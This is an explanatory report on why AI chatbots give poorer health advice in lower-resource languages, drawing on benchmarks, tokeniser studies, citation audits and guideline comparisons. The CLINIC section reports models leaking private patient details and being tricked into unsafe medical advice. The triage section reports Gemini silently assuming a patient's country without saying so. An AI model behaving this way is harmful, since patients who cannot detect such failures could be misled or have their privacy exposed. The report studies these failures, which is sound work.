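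The GlobMed team tested its 56 models in 12 languages, four of them African, and ran every test five times. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average accuracy, at 77.25%. The best open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, nearly matched it at 74.74%. Anyone can download that model, but it is far too large to run on an ordinary laptop. The smaller gpt-oss-20B scored 67.37%, and the weakest open model scored about 15%.

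The team then trained four small models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters further on GlobMed items in the 12 languages. MedGemma 4B improved from 42.00% to 57.30%, and Qwen3 4B improved from 43.80% to 62.17%, which is higher than the larger Gemma 3 27B scored without this extra training (58.84%). The gains were particularly large in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, and the best result in a lower-resource language was more than three times the original score.

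This encouraging result suggests that small models do poorly in these languages partly because they lacked suitable training. But the training items came from the same kinds of exam and logic questions as the test, and were translated in the same way, so the models may have learned how to answer such questions and not only how to understand medicine in Zulu. The team did not test whether the models write better answers to patients. Extra training can also make a model worse, as it did for the one in *HerHealthEval* that ended up labelling nearly everything in French and Arabic as routine.

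Medical training in general helps much less consistently. Of the medical models in the GlobMed tests, the MedGemma family showed the most reliable gains over the general models it was based on, at four to six points. Several others did worse than the models they started from, some by more than 20%.

The two studies had opposite results on whether MedGemma 27B does better than Gemma 3 27B in Zulu. In the GlobMed tests, MedGemma did better in all 12 languages. In *HealMed*, it scored six points higher than Gemma in English but nine points lower in Zulu. The GlobMed result is probably more reliable because it is based on 9,670 questions in each language. *HealMed* used a smaller test, and most of MedGemma's deficit there came from one set of 75 questions, on which it scored only 15%.

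### Beyond accuracy

A health chatbot should also admit when it doesn't know and keep personal details private. *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 18 such tasks in 15 languages. Most of the questions came from material on MedlinePlus, a US government health website with professional translations. The lower-resource languages were Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali.

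In one test, researchers told each model to decline if it was unsure, then counted how often it did so instead of giving a wrong answer. Every model did worst in the lower-resource languages. DeepSeek-R1, a large open model, declined 91% of the time in the middle group (Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali) and 84% in the lowest. Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, dropped from 91% to 25% between the same groups. Someone who trusts Phi-4-mini in Russian because it admits when it is unsure could be misled in a lower-resource language such as Hausa.

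Another test used questions about drugs approved in 2025, after the models' training had ended. The three proprietary models correctly declined to answer at least 94% of the time in the lower-resource languages, about as often as in the higher-resource ones. The ten open models declined between 18% and 74% of the time in the lower-resource languages, but most of them also did poorly in the higher-resource ones.

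Some small models scored better in lower-resource languages on certain tests. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B revealed private details from a patient's notes in 52% of tests in higher-resource languages and 41% in lower-resource ones. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters resisted 45% of attempts to trick it into unsafe medical advice in higher-resource languages and 70% in lower-resource ones. It may not have been more careful in the lower-resource languages, because a model that can't follow a request in Somali can't comply with it either. The same model also leaked private details more often in lower-resource languages (79%) than in higher-resource ones (50%).

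The test of gender stereotypes is harder to interpret. It counts how often a model fills a gap in a medical sentence with a gender-neutral word such as "they". Swahili pronouns don't distinguish between "he" and "she", so the score depends partly on grammar.

On average across all the tasks, the models did best in higher-resource languages and worst in lower-resource ones. Ghosh and colleagues used other language models to score many of the answers, which raises the same doubts as the judge in the *HealMed* tests. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier. The results are evidence that an accurate model can still fail in other ways, but they are weaker evidence of how often the newest models do.

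### What developers report about newer models

The newest models in the *HealMed* tests came out in May and June 2026, and their makers have released stronger ones since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results on HealthBench, a test that scores a model's replies in health conversations against physicians' criteria. OpenAI published the card on September 3, then corrected Astra's HealthBench scores on September 22 because it had set up the test wrongly.

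An overall HealthBench score combines many conversations, so it can't show whether a model gives a Yoruba speaker worse advice than it gives an English speaker. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* tested a few earlier models on 30 HealthBench items in six languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. The gap between languages persisted, though 30 items are too few to measure it precisely.

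Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which announced its November models, highlights improvements in coding, reasoning and vision. None of its section headings mentions health or languages. That is not evidence of a gap, since a model can get better at Hausa without the company announcing it.

According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements*, more than 260 physicians, together covering 60 countries and 49 languages, support OpenAI's health work. OpenAI said physicians found fewer failures in GPT-5.5 Instant's answers than in answers from older models or answers written by physicians. These failures included missed warning signs and advice that did not suit the local health system, both of which matter in languages other than English.

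OpenAI also said that the share of ChatGPT's health answers with at least one suspected factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. But an overall figure depends mostly on the languages people use most. If one health conversation in a thousand were in Hausa, the overall share could fall by 71% even if the Hausa answers had not improved.

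## Why do models answer worse in some languages?

Models answer worse in some languages mainly because they learned from far less text in those languages, and because they may fail to recall a fact learned in English when asked in another language. The evidence for both causes is fairly good. Other likely causes are the way software splits text into pieces, medical and safety training that is mostly in English, and a shortage of good web pages in those languages, but it is harder to tell how much these lower the quality of answers.

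Suppose a parent in northern Nigeria asks a chatbot in Hausa what to do about a child's fever. The chatbot handles the question in several stages, and quality can drop at each one.

### Splitting the question into tokens

First, a program called a tokeniser splits the question into tokens, the pieces of text that a model works with. Developers usually build a tokeniser by starting with single bytes, the units computers store text in, and repeatedly merging the pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text. Common English words end up as single tokens, while words from a language that is rare in the sample stay split into several tokens.

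In *FLEXITOKENS* (2025), a standard tokeniser splits the Urdu version of "39-year-old SpongeBob was diagnosed with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy in Mumbai" into 107 tokens. The English sentence has 79 characters, so it would need at most 79 tokens, one per character, and probably far fewer. *Tokka-Bench* (2026) found that a recent OpenAI tokeniser averages 1.3 tokens per English word. At that rate, these nine words would need about 12 tokens, or a few more because the medical terms are long. The problem isn't Urdu itself, because the experimental tokeniser in *FLEXITOKENS* needed only 17 tokens for the same Urdu sentence.

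Commercial tokenisers have improved. In University of New Mexico's *How LLMs read* (2026), an Arabic request for a train ticket takes 34 tokens with GPT-4's tokeniser and 19 with GPT-5's. The English version takes 13 with either. But Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, found that every African language tested still needed more tokens than English with GPT-5's tokeniser. The median was 1.88 times as many, and Amharic needed 7.4 times as many.

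Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token, and models generate answers one token at a time. An answer in Amharic would therefore cost about seven times as much as the same answer in English and take about seven times as long. A model can also process only a limited number of tokens at once, so a long conversation in Amharic reaches the limit sooner, and the model may lose details from the beginning, such as the child's age.

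The penalty is often larger for small local models. In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, Roy, Roy and Patel (2026) translated 120 short pieces of programming help and counted how many tokens each language needed per English token.

| Language | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 1.56 | 4.50 | 4.44 |
| Hindi | 1.72 | 4.86 | 5.20 |
| Tamil | 2.09 | 6.55 | 6.57 |
| Yoruba | 2.37 | 3.18 | 3.33 |

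Reading 1,000 short Yoruba questions costs an online service only about 18 US cents extra at GPT-4o's prices. On a laptop, the delay matters more. A laptop that writes ten tokens a second takes 20 seconds to write a 200-token answer in English, but more than two minutes to write the same answer in Tamil at Qwen's ratio of Tamil to English tokens. Medical text may have different ratios, and fluent speakers fully checked only the Bengali and Hindi translations.

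It is less clear whether splitting words into more tokens makes answers less accurate. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models on exam questions in five subjects and 16 African languages. In all 50 combinations of model and subject, accuracy was lower in languages that needed more tokens per word, but only 12 of these relationships remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. These are correlations, and the extra tokens may not cause the errors. When a language is rare in the training text, its words tend to be split into more tokens and the model also tends to learn little of it.

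Data shortages don't explain all of the fragmentation either. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) describes a tokeniser for English and Nepali that needed about 4.4 tokens per Nepali word. Two rounds of adding more Nepali text did not change the figure. The cause was a rule, inherited from GPT-2, that treats only letters as parts of a word. Nepali writes many vowels as marks attached to letters, so the rule cut words at every vowel sign.

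A larger model with the same tokeniser splits text the same way. A better tokeniser reduces the difference in token counts between languages but doesn't eliminate it. Somide found that the best current tokeniser for African languages, Gemma 4's, needed an average of 2.38 times as many tokens for these languages as for English, down from 3.31 times with an older OpenAI tokeniser.

### Too little text to learn from

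The model's answer about the fever depends on what it has learned, mostly from web pages. Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose copies of web pages are a major source of training text, has far more pages in some languages than you would expect from their numbers of speakers. The table uses figures from *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026).

| Language | Share of Common Crawl pages | Share of the world's speakers |
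|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% |
| German | 5.7% | 1.6% |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% |

The imbalance is not fading quickly. English was the language of 49.5% of websites in August 2026, up from 49.2% a year earlier, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). These figures count sites, so they aren't directly comparable with the share of pages.

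African languages have much less text. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found that these languages make up less than 0.5% of FineWeb2, a collection of more than four billion non-English web documents. *AfriqueLLM* (2026), a project to train models further on African languages, combined several collections and had about 2.9 billion tokens of Swahili, 500 million of Hausa, 350 million of Zulu and 258 million of Yoruba. The researchers aimed for roughly a billion tokens per language, so they reused the Hausa text up to three times and the Yoruba text up to five. Hausa has about 77 million speakers, according to *AfrIFact* (2026). Only a fraction of the Hausa text is likely to be about health.

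These shares are only a rough guide to what the leading models learn from. Companies rarely publish the mix of languages in their training data, and they can buy, translate or generate more text.

Models generally do better in languages with more text, as Azime and colleagues show for African languages. This is a correlation, but small models improved after the GlobMed team gave them extra training, which is experimental support for a causal link.

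Making a model larger may not narrow the gap by itself. Google's Gemma 2 comes in versions with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters. On a set of general language tasks reviewed by Azime and colleagues, the larger version scored 10.6 points higher in English but only 3.9 points higher in African languages (43.5 against 39.6), so the gap grew. Gemma 3, a newer model of the same size, scored 52.6 in African languages and slightly lower than the larger Gemma 2 in English. Changes in how Google trained the model therefore seem to have improved its African-language scores more than tripling its size did.

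### Facts that don't carry over

A model may learn from English pages that malaria can kill a child within a day, yet leave this out when it answers in Hausa. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) gives an example of a model that answers a factual question correctly in English and German but makes up answers in lower-resource languages.

One explanation is that models store separate versions of a fact for different languages. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) trained models in a controlled setting and found that this separation began very early in training. It was stronger when the model could easily tell which language a text was in and when the language was a useful clue to the content. This is experimental evidence of a cause, but the setting was much simpler than a commercial chatbot's training.

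*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tested the idea with English and Persian. The researchers removed all mention of certain subjects from a model's Persian training text, so it could have learned about them only in English. They then asked it about those subjects in Persian, using a test designed to limit guessing from superficial clues. The model scored 39.9%, compared with about 26% for a model with no relevant knowledge, so some facts carried over from English but most did not.

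Outsiders can't control the text a real chatbot is trained on, but they can ask it the same question in two languages. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) did this in *INCLUDE-2.0* with more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from local exams and licence tests, using GPT-5.5 to translate each one into English. A model that answers correctly only in English has probably learned the fact but failed to use it in the original language, while a model that is wrong in both may never have learned it.

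The next table shows accuracy on questions whose answers are the same everywhere, such as biochemistry questions, and on questions about local knowledge that rarely appears in English sources. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Same everywhere: original language | Same everywhere: English | Local knowledge: original language | Local knowledge: English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1% | 75.5% | 75.2% | 63.3% |
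| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 76.0% | 72.5% | 63.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 60.1% | 69.7% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.5% | 53.8% | 29.5% | 35.4% |

Qwen and Llama clearly had knowledge in English that they failed to use in other languages. Llama lost 16 points on questions whose answers don't depend on the country. Nearly all the open models lost about as much on regional facts as on universal ones, with a difference of at most 5.8 points, so the main problem was probably with the language in general. A small local model could fail in the same way on a drug dose, which is the same in every language.

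The frontier models did better in the original languages than in English, but this doesn't mean a Hausa speaker now gets better answers than an English speaker. Nobody fully checked the English translations, and mistakes in them would lower the English scores. The gap appears even on questions with the same answer everywhere, where local sources should matter little, so translation errors plausibly explain part of it. If so, the weaker models' true losses in the original languages are larger than the table shows.

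The models seem to lack some facts altogether. On 13.6% of regional questions, the models as a group did no better than chance in either language. Among countries with many questions, this share was highest in Ghana and Nigeria. A question about a local remedy or clinic could have the same problem, in which case asking in English wouldn't help.

Romanou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that larger open models have a smaller performance gap between English and other languages. On average, the gap did seem to shrink with size within some model families. On questions with the same answer everywhere, Gemma 3's gap was 9.2 points at 4 billion parameters and 4.0 at 27 billion. But Apertus, an open family from Switzerland, had a gap of 9.2 points at both 8 billion and 70 billion.

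### Medical and safety training in English

Later training on examples and ratings can teach a model to ask how old the child is or to say when a fever needs urgent care. Most of these examples are probably in English, although companies rarely publish the details. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share datasets, English-only datasets account for 79% of all downloads, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*. In November 2025, the share was 68%. These figures include datasets of every kind, so they are only indirect evidence about medical training.

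Safety behaviour that a model learns mainly in English only partly carries over to other languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It reports that a pattern of activity inside Qwen3 32B, linked to the model's trained role as a helpful assistant, was weaker and less like the English one in languages with a smaller share of web pages. The differences remained after the researchers accounted for how finely the tokeniser split each language.

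This finding is correlational, and the researchers measured the model's internal activity, not its medical advice. The idea that English-centred training causes missing warnings in Hausa is therefore partly conjecture. Frontier models have small gaps, which suggests that they transfer more of this training to other languages, but they also have better data and tokenisers, so their size may not be the reason.

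### What a web search finds

If a chatbot searches the web and there are few good Hausa pages about childhood fever, it must rely on poorer ones, or on English pages that may not suit Nigeria. It is also less likely to find a fact-check of a local rumour.

Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Truth*, looked at which sources the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview cited in June and July 2026. They asked three mental health questions, including one about help for suicidal thoughts, in seven languages. Answers in English cited an average of 12.3 sources, compared with 9.2 in the other languages and 7.1 in Twi, a language of Ghana.

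Most of the difference in citations came from particular products. ChatGPT cited 17.5 sources on average in English and 4.3 in Twi, and a third of its Twi answers cited none. Google's AI Overview cited none in 30% of its Hindi answers, while Perplexity cited about nine or ten in every language. ChatGPT also cited no sources in 23% of its answers in Japanese, a higher-resource language.

Answers in the lower-resource languages cited local sources least often. Websites with a national address, such as .jp for Japan, made up 38% of citations in Japanese and Spanish but 3.3% in Twi and Nepali. Many other citations led to translated pages on foreign sites. Spanish answers most often cited Spanish-language pages from the US government, which could send someone in Peru to services not available there.

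Some sources were irrelevant. A Hindi question about how doctors diagnose depression brought up tickets for the musical *Hamilton*, apparently because of the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale. English searches had similar mix-ups, such as Wikipedia's page on mayonnaise appearing among links to the Mayo Clinic.

The audit directly tested how the language of a question changes the citations, but not whether the answers were worse. The researchers didn't check whether the cited pages supported the answers, and they ran every search from the United States, which may have reduced the number of local results. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how much good material exists in each language. That explanation fits the pattern, but the audit didn't test it. A stronger model may be better at reading an English page and explaining it in Twi, but it can't cite a Ghanaian health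 page that doesn't exist.

### Putting the answer into words

Finally, the model has to write its answer in Hausa. It may slip into another language, as the small models in the Hausa study and *HealMed* did. This happens more often in lower-resource languages, according to *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025).

*Language Confusion Gate* (2025) shows how these slips can happen. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The researchers examined the points where Qwen3 8B's likely choices included a token from another language. The wrong-language token ranked first 57% of the time, but a token in the right language was in the top three 99% of the time. The model usually had a suitable token available but gave too much weight to the wrong one. These probabilities are direct evidence from one small model, but they don't show how often larger models make the same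 mistake.

Choosing which language to answer in is harder when people mix languages. A Hausa speaker might describe a fever in Hausa but use the English name of a medicine. The model then has to infer from context which language the person wants (*OLA*, 2026).

Models probably get medical terms wrong more often when the right ones were rare in their training data, though the evidence for this is indirect. Models generally write lower-resource languages less well than they understand them. In the results that Azime and colleagues review, GPT-4.1 sorted texts by topic nearly as well in African languages (84.8) as in English (89.7), but its translation score was 47.3 for African languages and 73.1 for English. The two tasks use different scales, and languages with long words can score lower on translation, but the contrast between the tasks is large.

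Models can improve at understanding a language without improving at writing it. Gemma 3 27B correctly answered 62.4% of questions about African-language texts, up from 52.1% for Gemma 2 27B, but the score for translating into those languages fell from 39.1 to 33.1. A newer model could understand a parent's question better than an older one and still write a worse reply.

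## Should medical advice be the same in every language?

A patient who describes the same symptoms from the same place should get the same medical advice in any language. But good advice can differ between countries, because their guidelines, medicines and health services differ. Chatbots can confuse language with location, since the language of a question is often their only clue to where someone lives. Doctors disagree about how far answers should vary with language.

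### One set of symptoms in six languages

A 38-year-old has had a headache for two weeks, and painkillers don't help. Their vision is getting blurrier, they feel sick in the mornings and sometimes see spots. The cause could be a tension headache or dangerous pressure inside the skull. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described this patient to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages, 30 times in each, without saying where the patient lived. Wong asked the model to rate the severity from 1 to 10 and recommend the emergency room, a doctor's appointment or self-care.

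The average severity score was between 7.7 and 8.0 in every language, but the recommendations differed. The table shows how often the model recommended the emergency room, first with no location given and then with an added sentence saying the patient was in the United States.

| Language | No location | Patient in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 20% | 97% |
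| Spanish | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 0% | 47% |

The added sentence, the first of three controls, made a large difference in every language except English. This suggests that the model already tended to answer English questions as if the patient were American.

For the second control, Wong kept the question in English but placed the patient abroad. The model recommended the emergency room in two of 30 runs for Tokyo and none for Mumbai, compared with nine when the English question gave no location. The drop for Tokyo could partly be chance, but the drop for Mumbai is clearer.

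The third control tested whether the Japanese description sounded milder. Gemini translated it into English and assessed the translation. It recommended the emergency room in 11 of 30 runs, close to the nine for the original English version, so the Japanese text evidently contained the same medical information.

Together, the controls suggest that the model infers a country from the language and applies what it has learned about care there. In Japan, for example, patients usually go to a clinic first. The model's written reasons never mentioned location, so a patient could not have spotted and corrected the assumption.

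A guess about the country can't be the whole explanation, though. When Wong placed the patient in the United States, the model recommended the emergency room in 29 of 30 runs in Chinese but only 12 of 30 in English. The symptoms and the country were the same, so language must also have affected the advice in some other way. Perhaps the model treats someone who writes in Chinese from the United States as a visitor with no regular doctor, but the experiment did not test this.

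The experiment tested one model on one patient, with one wording per language, and no independent native speaker or doctor had checked the wording. Thirty runs measure how consistently the model answers one message, not how it would treat 30 patients. Wong had no clinicians' verdict to compare the answers with, so we can't tell whether 0% was too low or 30% too high. An "appointment" could also mean one this afternoon or one next month.

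Other models do not always switch to another country's guidelines when the language changes. Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 cases for *Cultural bias in large language models’ ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, all about scans of the brain and nervous system in which US guidelines conflict with guidelines from elsewhere. For a suspected stroke, for example, US protocols start with a CT scan, while French ones favour an early MRI. Three models, from the United States, France and China, each followed the US guideline in 27 of the 30 cases in English. In French, they followed it in 24 to 26 cases.

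These were older models answering doctors' questions, which may explain the difference from Wong's results. But given both studies, a user can't predict which country's medicine a chatbot will apply. One model may give a Hindi speaker in California advice meant for India, while another may give a French speaker in Lille advice meant for the United States.

### Two views of a correct answer

*Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) divides earlier research into two camps. The first holds that medical truth does not depend on language. A drug acts on the body the same way whether the patient speaks Spanish or Hausa, so if the answers differ, at least one patient is getting a worse one. Many test designers assume this. Two of the tests in the review translate a Spanish medical licensing exam into other languages and keep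 the Spanish doctors' answers as the correct ones in every language.

Researchers in the second camp reply that much medical advice is about what to do next, which depends on guidelines, available drugs and how patients get to see a doctor. Some also argue that answers should reflect a culture's own ideas about illness and healing. This is more controversial because it can affect which treatments a patient hears about.

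Screening for bowel cancer shows how much guidelines can differ between countries with access to the same research. The next table is based on Nakajima, Saito and Nishikawa (2026), *Global variability in colorectal cancer screening guidelines*. A colonoscopy examines the whole large bowel with a camera, while a sigmoidoscopy examines only the lower part.

| Country | Ages | Recommended tests |
|---|---|---|
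| Japan | 40–74 | Stool test every 1–2 years |
| United States | 45–75 | Choice of several, including a yearly stool test or a colonoscopy every 10 years |
| Canada | 50–74 | Stool test every 2 years or sigmoidoscopy every 10 |
| France | 50–74 | Stool test every 2 years |
| Germany | Over 50 | Colonoscopy every 10 years, sigmoidoscopy every 5, or stool test every 1–2 |
| Italy | 50–69 | Stool test every 2 years, or one sigmoidoscopy at 55–64 |
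| United Kingdom | 51–65 | Stool test every 2 years |

A chatbot should therefore tell a 47-year-old in the United States to get screened, and tell one in France with no special risk that they can wait. The guidelines differ partly for practical reasons. The British range dates from 2018, when the experts would have preferred 50 to 74 but hospitals could not do enough colonoscopies to follow up all the positive results. The US panel chose 45 after a modelling study estimated that starting five years earlier would add 22 to 27 years of life per 1,000 people.

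Treatment for osteoporosis, a disease that makes bones fragile, also varies by country. Cortet, Guañabens and colleagues (2024), in *Similarities and differences between European guidelines for the management of postmenopausal osteoporosis*, found that guidelines in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the UK all define the disease the same way. The guidelines differ on how to measure a patient's fracture risk and how high it must be to justify treatment. The countries also differ in what insurers and health services will pay for.

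These differences can decide whether someone gets a drug. Suppose a 65-year-old woman has moderately low bone density and has never broken a bone, and her risk over the next ten years is 12% for a major fracture and 2% for a hip fracture. According to *Prevalence of Low Bone Density and Fracture Risk* (Bischoff, Sewerin and colleagues, 2026), US guidance recommends treating such a patient if her risk is at least 20% for a major fracture or 3% for a hip fracture, so she would not qualify. Germany uses its own calculator, but one study put its threshold for women at the equivalent of a 10% risk of a major fracture, which she exceeds.

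Both examples support adapting advice to a country, not to a language. Canada, the UK and the United States start bowel screening at three different ages, and a chatbot could explain all three in English. Someone who asks in Spanish might be in Madrid, Buenos Aires or rural Oaxaca.

Models also often fail to give the right local advice. In *Dr. LLM Will See You Now*, Zeng, Steinke and colleagues (2025) queried ChatGPT-4.5 from four countries in April 2025, using 54 cases about bowel screening and follow-up. Its answers fully matched local guidance or expert opinion in 41% of cases in Romania, 50% in Canada, 56% in the UK and 63% in Italy. Asking in Romanian instead of English did not change the score, and asking in Italian raised it by one case.

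### What professionals prefer

Bui and colleagues also surveyed 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States, including 170 in medicine, 121 in language technology and 57 in anthropology. They asked them to choose between the two views. The first was that the language of a question should not influence the answer, which should rest only on current scientific knowledge. The second was that language is part of cultural identity, so the answer should follow the medical practices of the culture the language belongs to.

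Averaged over the three countries, 54% of the medical professionals and 61% of the language technologists preferred giving the same advice in every language, compared with 19% of the anthropologists. The share of medical professionals who preferred cultural adaptation was 35% in Germany, 47% in Spain and 57% in the United States. Germany was the only country where the medical professionals' preference was statistically significant.

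The survey's wording probably made opinion look more divided than it is. Neither option mentioned where the patient lives, so a doctor who wanted the same advice in every language but different advice in each country had no good choice. The optional comments support this reading. Of the 44 relevant ones, 13 mainly said that the medical content should stay the same while how it is communicated may change, and eight said that language and culture are different things. Another seven warned that adaptation could introduce harmful bias.

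Only a small minority of respondents made these comments, so we can't infer from them what most respondents thought. The survey also included no patients and nobody from a lower-income country. Which approach leads to better results for patients matters more than which one professionals prefer, but Bui and colleagues found no study that had tested this.

### HealthBench and its critics

The same disagreement affects how developers measure progress. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 5,000 realistic health conversations. Doctors wrote a rubric for each one, listing things a good answer should or should not contain, and gave each item between -10 and +10 points. An AI judge decides which items apply to a model's answer, and the score is the total of their points divided by the most an answer could earn. If a rubric has three desirable items worth 10, 6 and 4 points and one error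 worth -5, an answer that includes the first two items but makes the error scores (10 + 6 - 5) ÷ 20 = 0.55.

In *Beyond the Rubric*, Dey and colleagues (2025) used HealthBench to test Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot about sexual and reproductive health for women in a poor community in Mumbai. The chatbot answered 244 of the 330 questions they selected. Its scores were consistently low, although local health workers had rated several of the answers highly.

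Some of the lost points had little to do with medical quality. When asked what a contraceptive coil costs, Myna Bolo replied that government hospitals in India fit one free, but the rubric required information about insurance cover and prices of up to $1,300. The chatbot also lost points on a question about whether it is legal to breastfeed in public, because it answered that no Indian law forbids it but left out the legal protection in the United States.

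Other complaints are less convincing. When asked which fish are safe in pregnancy, Myna Bolo recommended local ones such as rohu and pomfret, while the rubric required a list of high-mercury fish to avoid. Dey and colleagues object that the list reflects the American market, but the answer named no fish to avoid, and a warning adapted to Mumbai's markets would have been useful. The researchers don't report how many of the low scores were unfair. They tested the chatbot in English, so their criticism is about differences between places, not languages.

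Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) measured the problem more systematically in *JHealthBench-L*. They translated 79 HealthBench conversations and their rubrics into Japanese, then had doctors adapt them to Japan's health system. When they scored the same answers with both versions, the verdict changed on 17.7% of the reworded items. Scoring unchanged items a second time altered 7.3% of verdicts, so the rewording accounts for perhaps ten percentage points.

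In one conversation about sudden chest pain, Claude Opus 5.5 told the patient to call 119, Japan's ambulance number, and not to drive. This answer scored 0.51 on the translated rubric, which gave points for Brazil's emergency numbers, and 0.84 on the Japanese one. The original conversation was in Brazilian Portuguese, and the team did not need to adapt it for Japan, so the conversation probably never mentioned Brazil. If so, the doctors who wrote the rubric inferred the patient's country from the language, much as Gemini seems to have done in Wong's experiment.

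Adapting the rubrics raised the average score of 18 models by only 0.027 and barely changed their ranking. A translated test may be good enough for choosing between models, but not for judging whether a particular answer is safe in Japan. The original rubrics also had faults unrelated to foreign assumptions. These made up more than a third of the faults the team corrected in its checks, and one took off points for correct first aid.

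### Depression in Chinese and English

Gemini rated the headache as equally serious in every language, and only its recommendation changed. Different severity ratings for the same illness would be harder to defend. Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, found such differences when GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B sorted social media posts into four levels of depression, from minimal to severe, in English and in a Chinese translation.

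GPT-4o underrated 43 posts only in Chinese and 11 only in English. For Qwen3, the figures were 46 and 17. The difference between languages was largest for posts about moderate and severe depression, where a low rating could do the most harm. English and Chinese both have plenty of digital text, so a shortage of training data probably doesn't explain the difference.

Most of this doesn't show up in overall accuracy. GPT-4o was right on 44.6% of posts in English and 43.3% in Chinese, and the figures are close partly because it also overrated fewer posts in Chinese. Both models did so poorly in both languages that neither should decide who needs help.

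Xu and Hu also gave the models questionnaires that measure prejudice against people with mental illness. Both models generally gave more stigmatising answers in Chinese. They were also worse at recognising stigmatising remarks in Chinese conversations. Qwen3 detected 54.7% of such remarks in English and 44.1% in Chinese.

Xu and Hu suggest that the models may have learned different attitudes to mental illness from texts in each language, and they leave open whether the differences are errors or meaningful cultural variation. Culture does affect how people express distress, and psychiatric research has found that Chinese patients may describe depression more through physical symptoms. A model that took this into account could reasonably give two differently worded posts the same rating. But here the posts had the same content, and translating them did not change how depressed the writers were.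 The lower ratings in Chinese are therefore better treated as an error. Some of the difference may come from the machine translation, although a second translation method gave broadly similar results.

### Location for the care, language for the wording

Wong proposes that language should determine how a model communicates, while the patient's location determines which health system's norms it follows. This would help the Hindi speaker in San Francisco with the headache. In Hindi, Gemini never recommended the emergency room without a location, but did so in 22 of 30 runs when given a location in the United States. A chatbot that asks where someone is could also give the right ambulance number and age for bowel screening.

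Changes in wording can also be useful. When a woman asked whether to worry about a period that was nearly two weeks late, Myna Bolo suggested a pregnancy test "if there's a chance". The HealthBench rubric required it to recommend a test if she was sexually active. Dey and colleagues argue that the softer phrase is more respectful in India, where sex before marriage is often taboo, and the practical advice is the same.

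But telling a model the location does not guarantee equal advice. Gemini's answers about a patient in the United States still ranged from 40% in English to 97% in Chinese, so developers would have to keep the location the same and compare languages. A model may also not know the local guidelines. When Bazerbachi and colleagues told the models to follow a named guideline from outside the United States, the models did so correctly in only 9 to 11 of 30 cases. With the full text attached, they followed it correctly in 24 to 27.

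Knowing where a patient is now may also not be enough to give good advice. A child in London who has just returned from northern Nigeria with a fever may need a malaria test, though the family should get it through British services. Someone without insurance or immigration papers may be unable to see a doctor in the usual way. A 70-year-old in Britain might want to know that the experts in 2018 would have screened people of that age if hospitals had had the capacity. A good answer would separate what is medically worthwhile from what the local health service offers.

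Traditional remedies are harder to handle this way because people disagree about the treatment itself. Bui and colleagues describe a Chinese medical test whose makers say that translated English questions overlook traditional Chinese medicine. They also describe *Africa Health Check*, which criticises models for defaulting to Western treatments and states that about 80% of Africans rely on herbal medicine for primary care. A chatbot that ignores these remedies may lose people's trust, and it can't warn them about a herb that interacts with their medicine.

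Yet a remedy's popularity is weak evidence that it works. Whether a herb cures malaria is a factual question with the same answer in Kano and London. A model can use a person's location to work out which remedies people there are likely to use and what the national guidelines say about them, but not to decide how to respond when a health ministry approves a remedy on weak evidence. Someone who thinks answers should follow a culture's own understanding of healing might defer to the ministry, while someone who wants answers based only on science would not.

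A woman who had given birth two weeks earlier wrote to the chatbot Myna Bolo that she felt depressed, cried every day and could not sleep well. She asked for medicines, perhaps herbal, or a home remedy. The chatbot told her that this was normal and suggested talking to family, meditating, and drinking warm turmeric milk and chamomile tea. It advised seeing a doctor or therapist if the feelings did not go away.

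The rubric gave points for naming antidepressants such as sertraline. Dey and colleagues reasonably reply that she could not get these drugs without a prescription and that Myna Bolo was designed to leave such decisions to a doctor. But the answer also left out when to get urgent help, for example if she had thoughts of harming herself or the baby. It could have included that warning and still suggested the milk and the tea.

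## Who is most exposed?

The people most exposed to bad AI health advice are probably those who ask about serious problems in a language the model handles poorly and have no clinician to correct a mistake. Some immigrants with little English and some parents in countries with few doctors fit this description. But most studies measure only one or two parts of the risk, and the largest body of evidence from real conversations doesn't compare languages.

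### Five factors that multiply

Exposure depends on how often people ask, how serious their questions are, how poor the answers are in their language, whether they can spot an error, and whether they can reach a clinician. The language gap is only one of these five factors. The table shows how they combine, using invented numbers for two groups whose members each ask one question a month.

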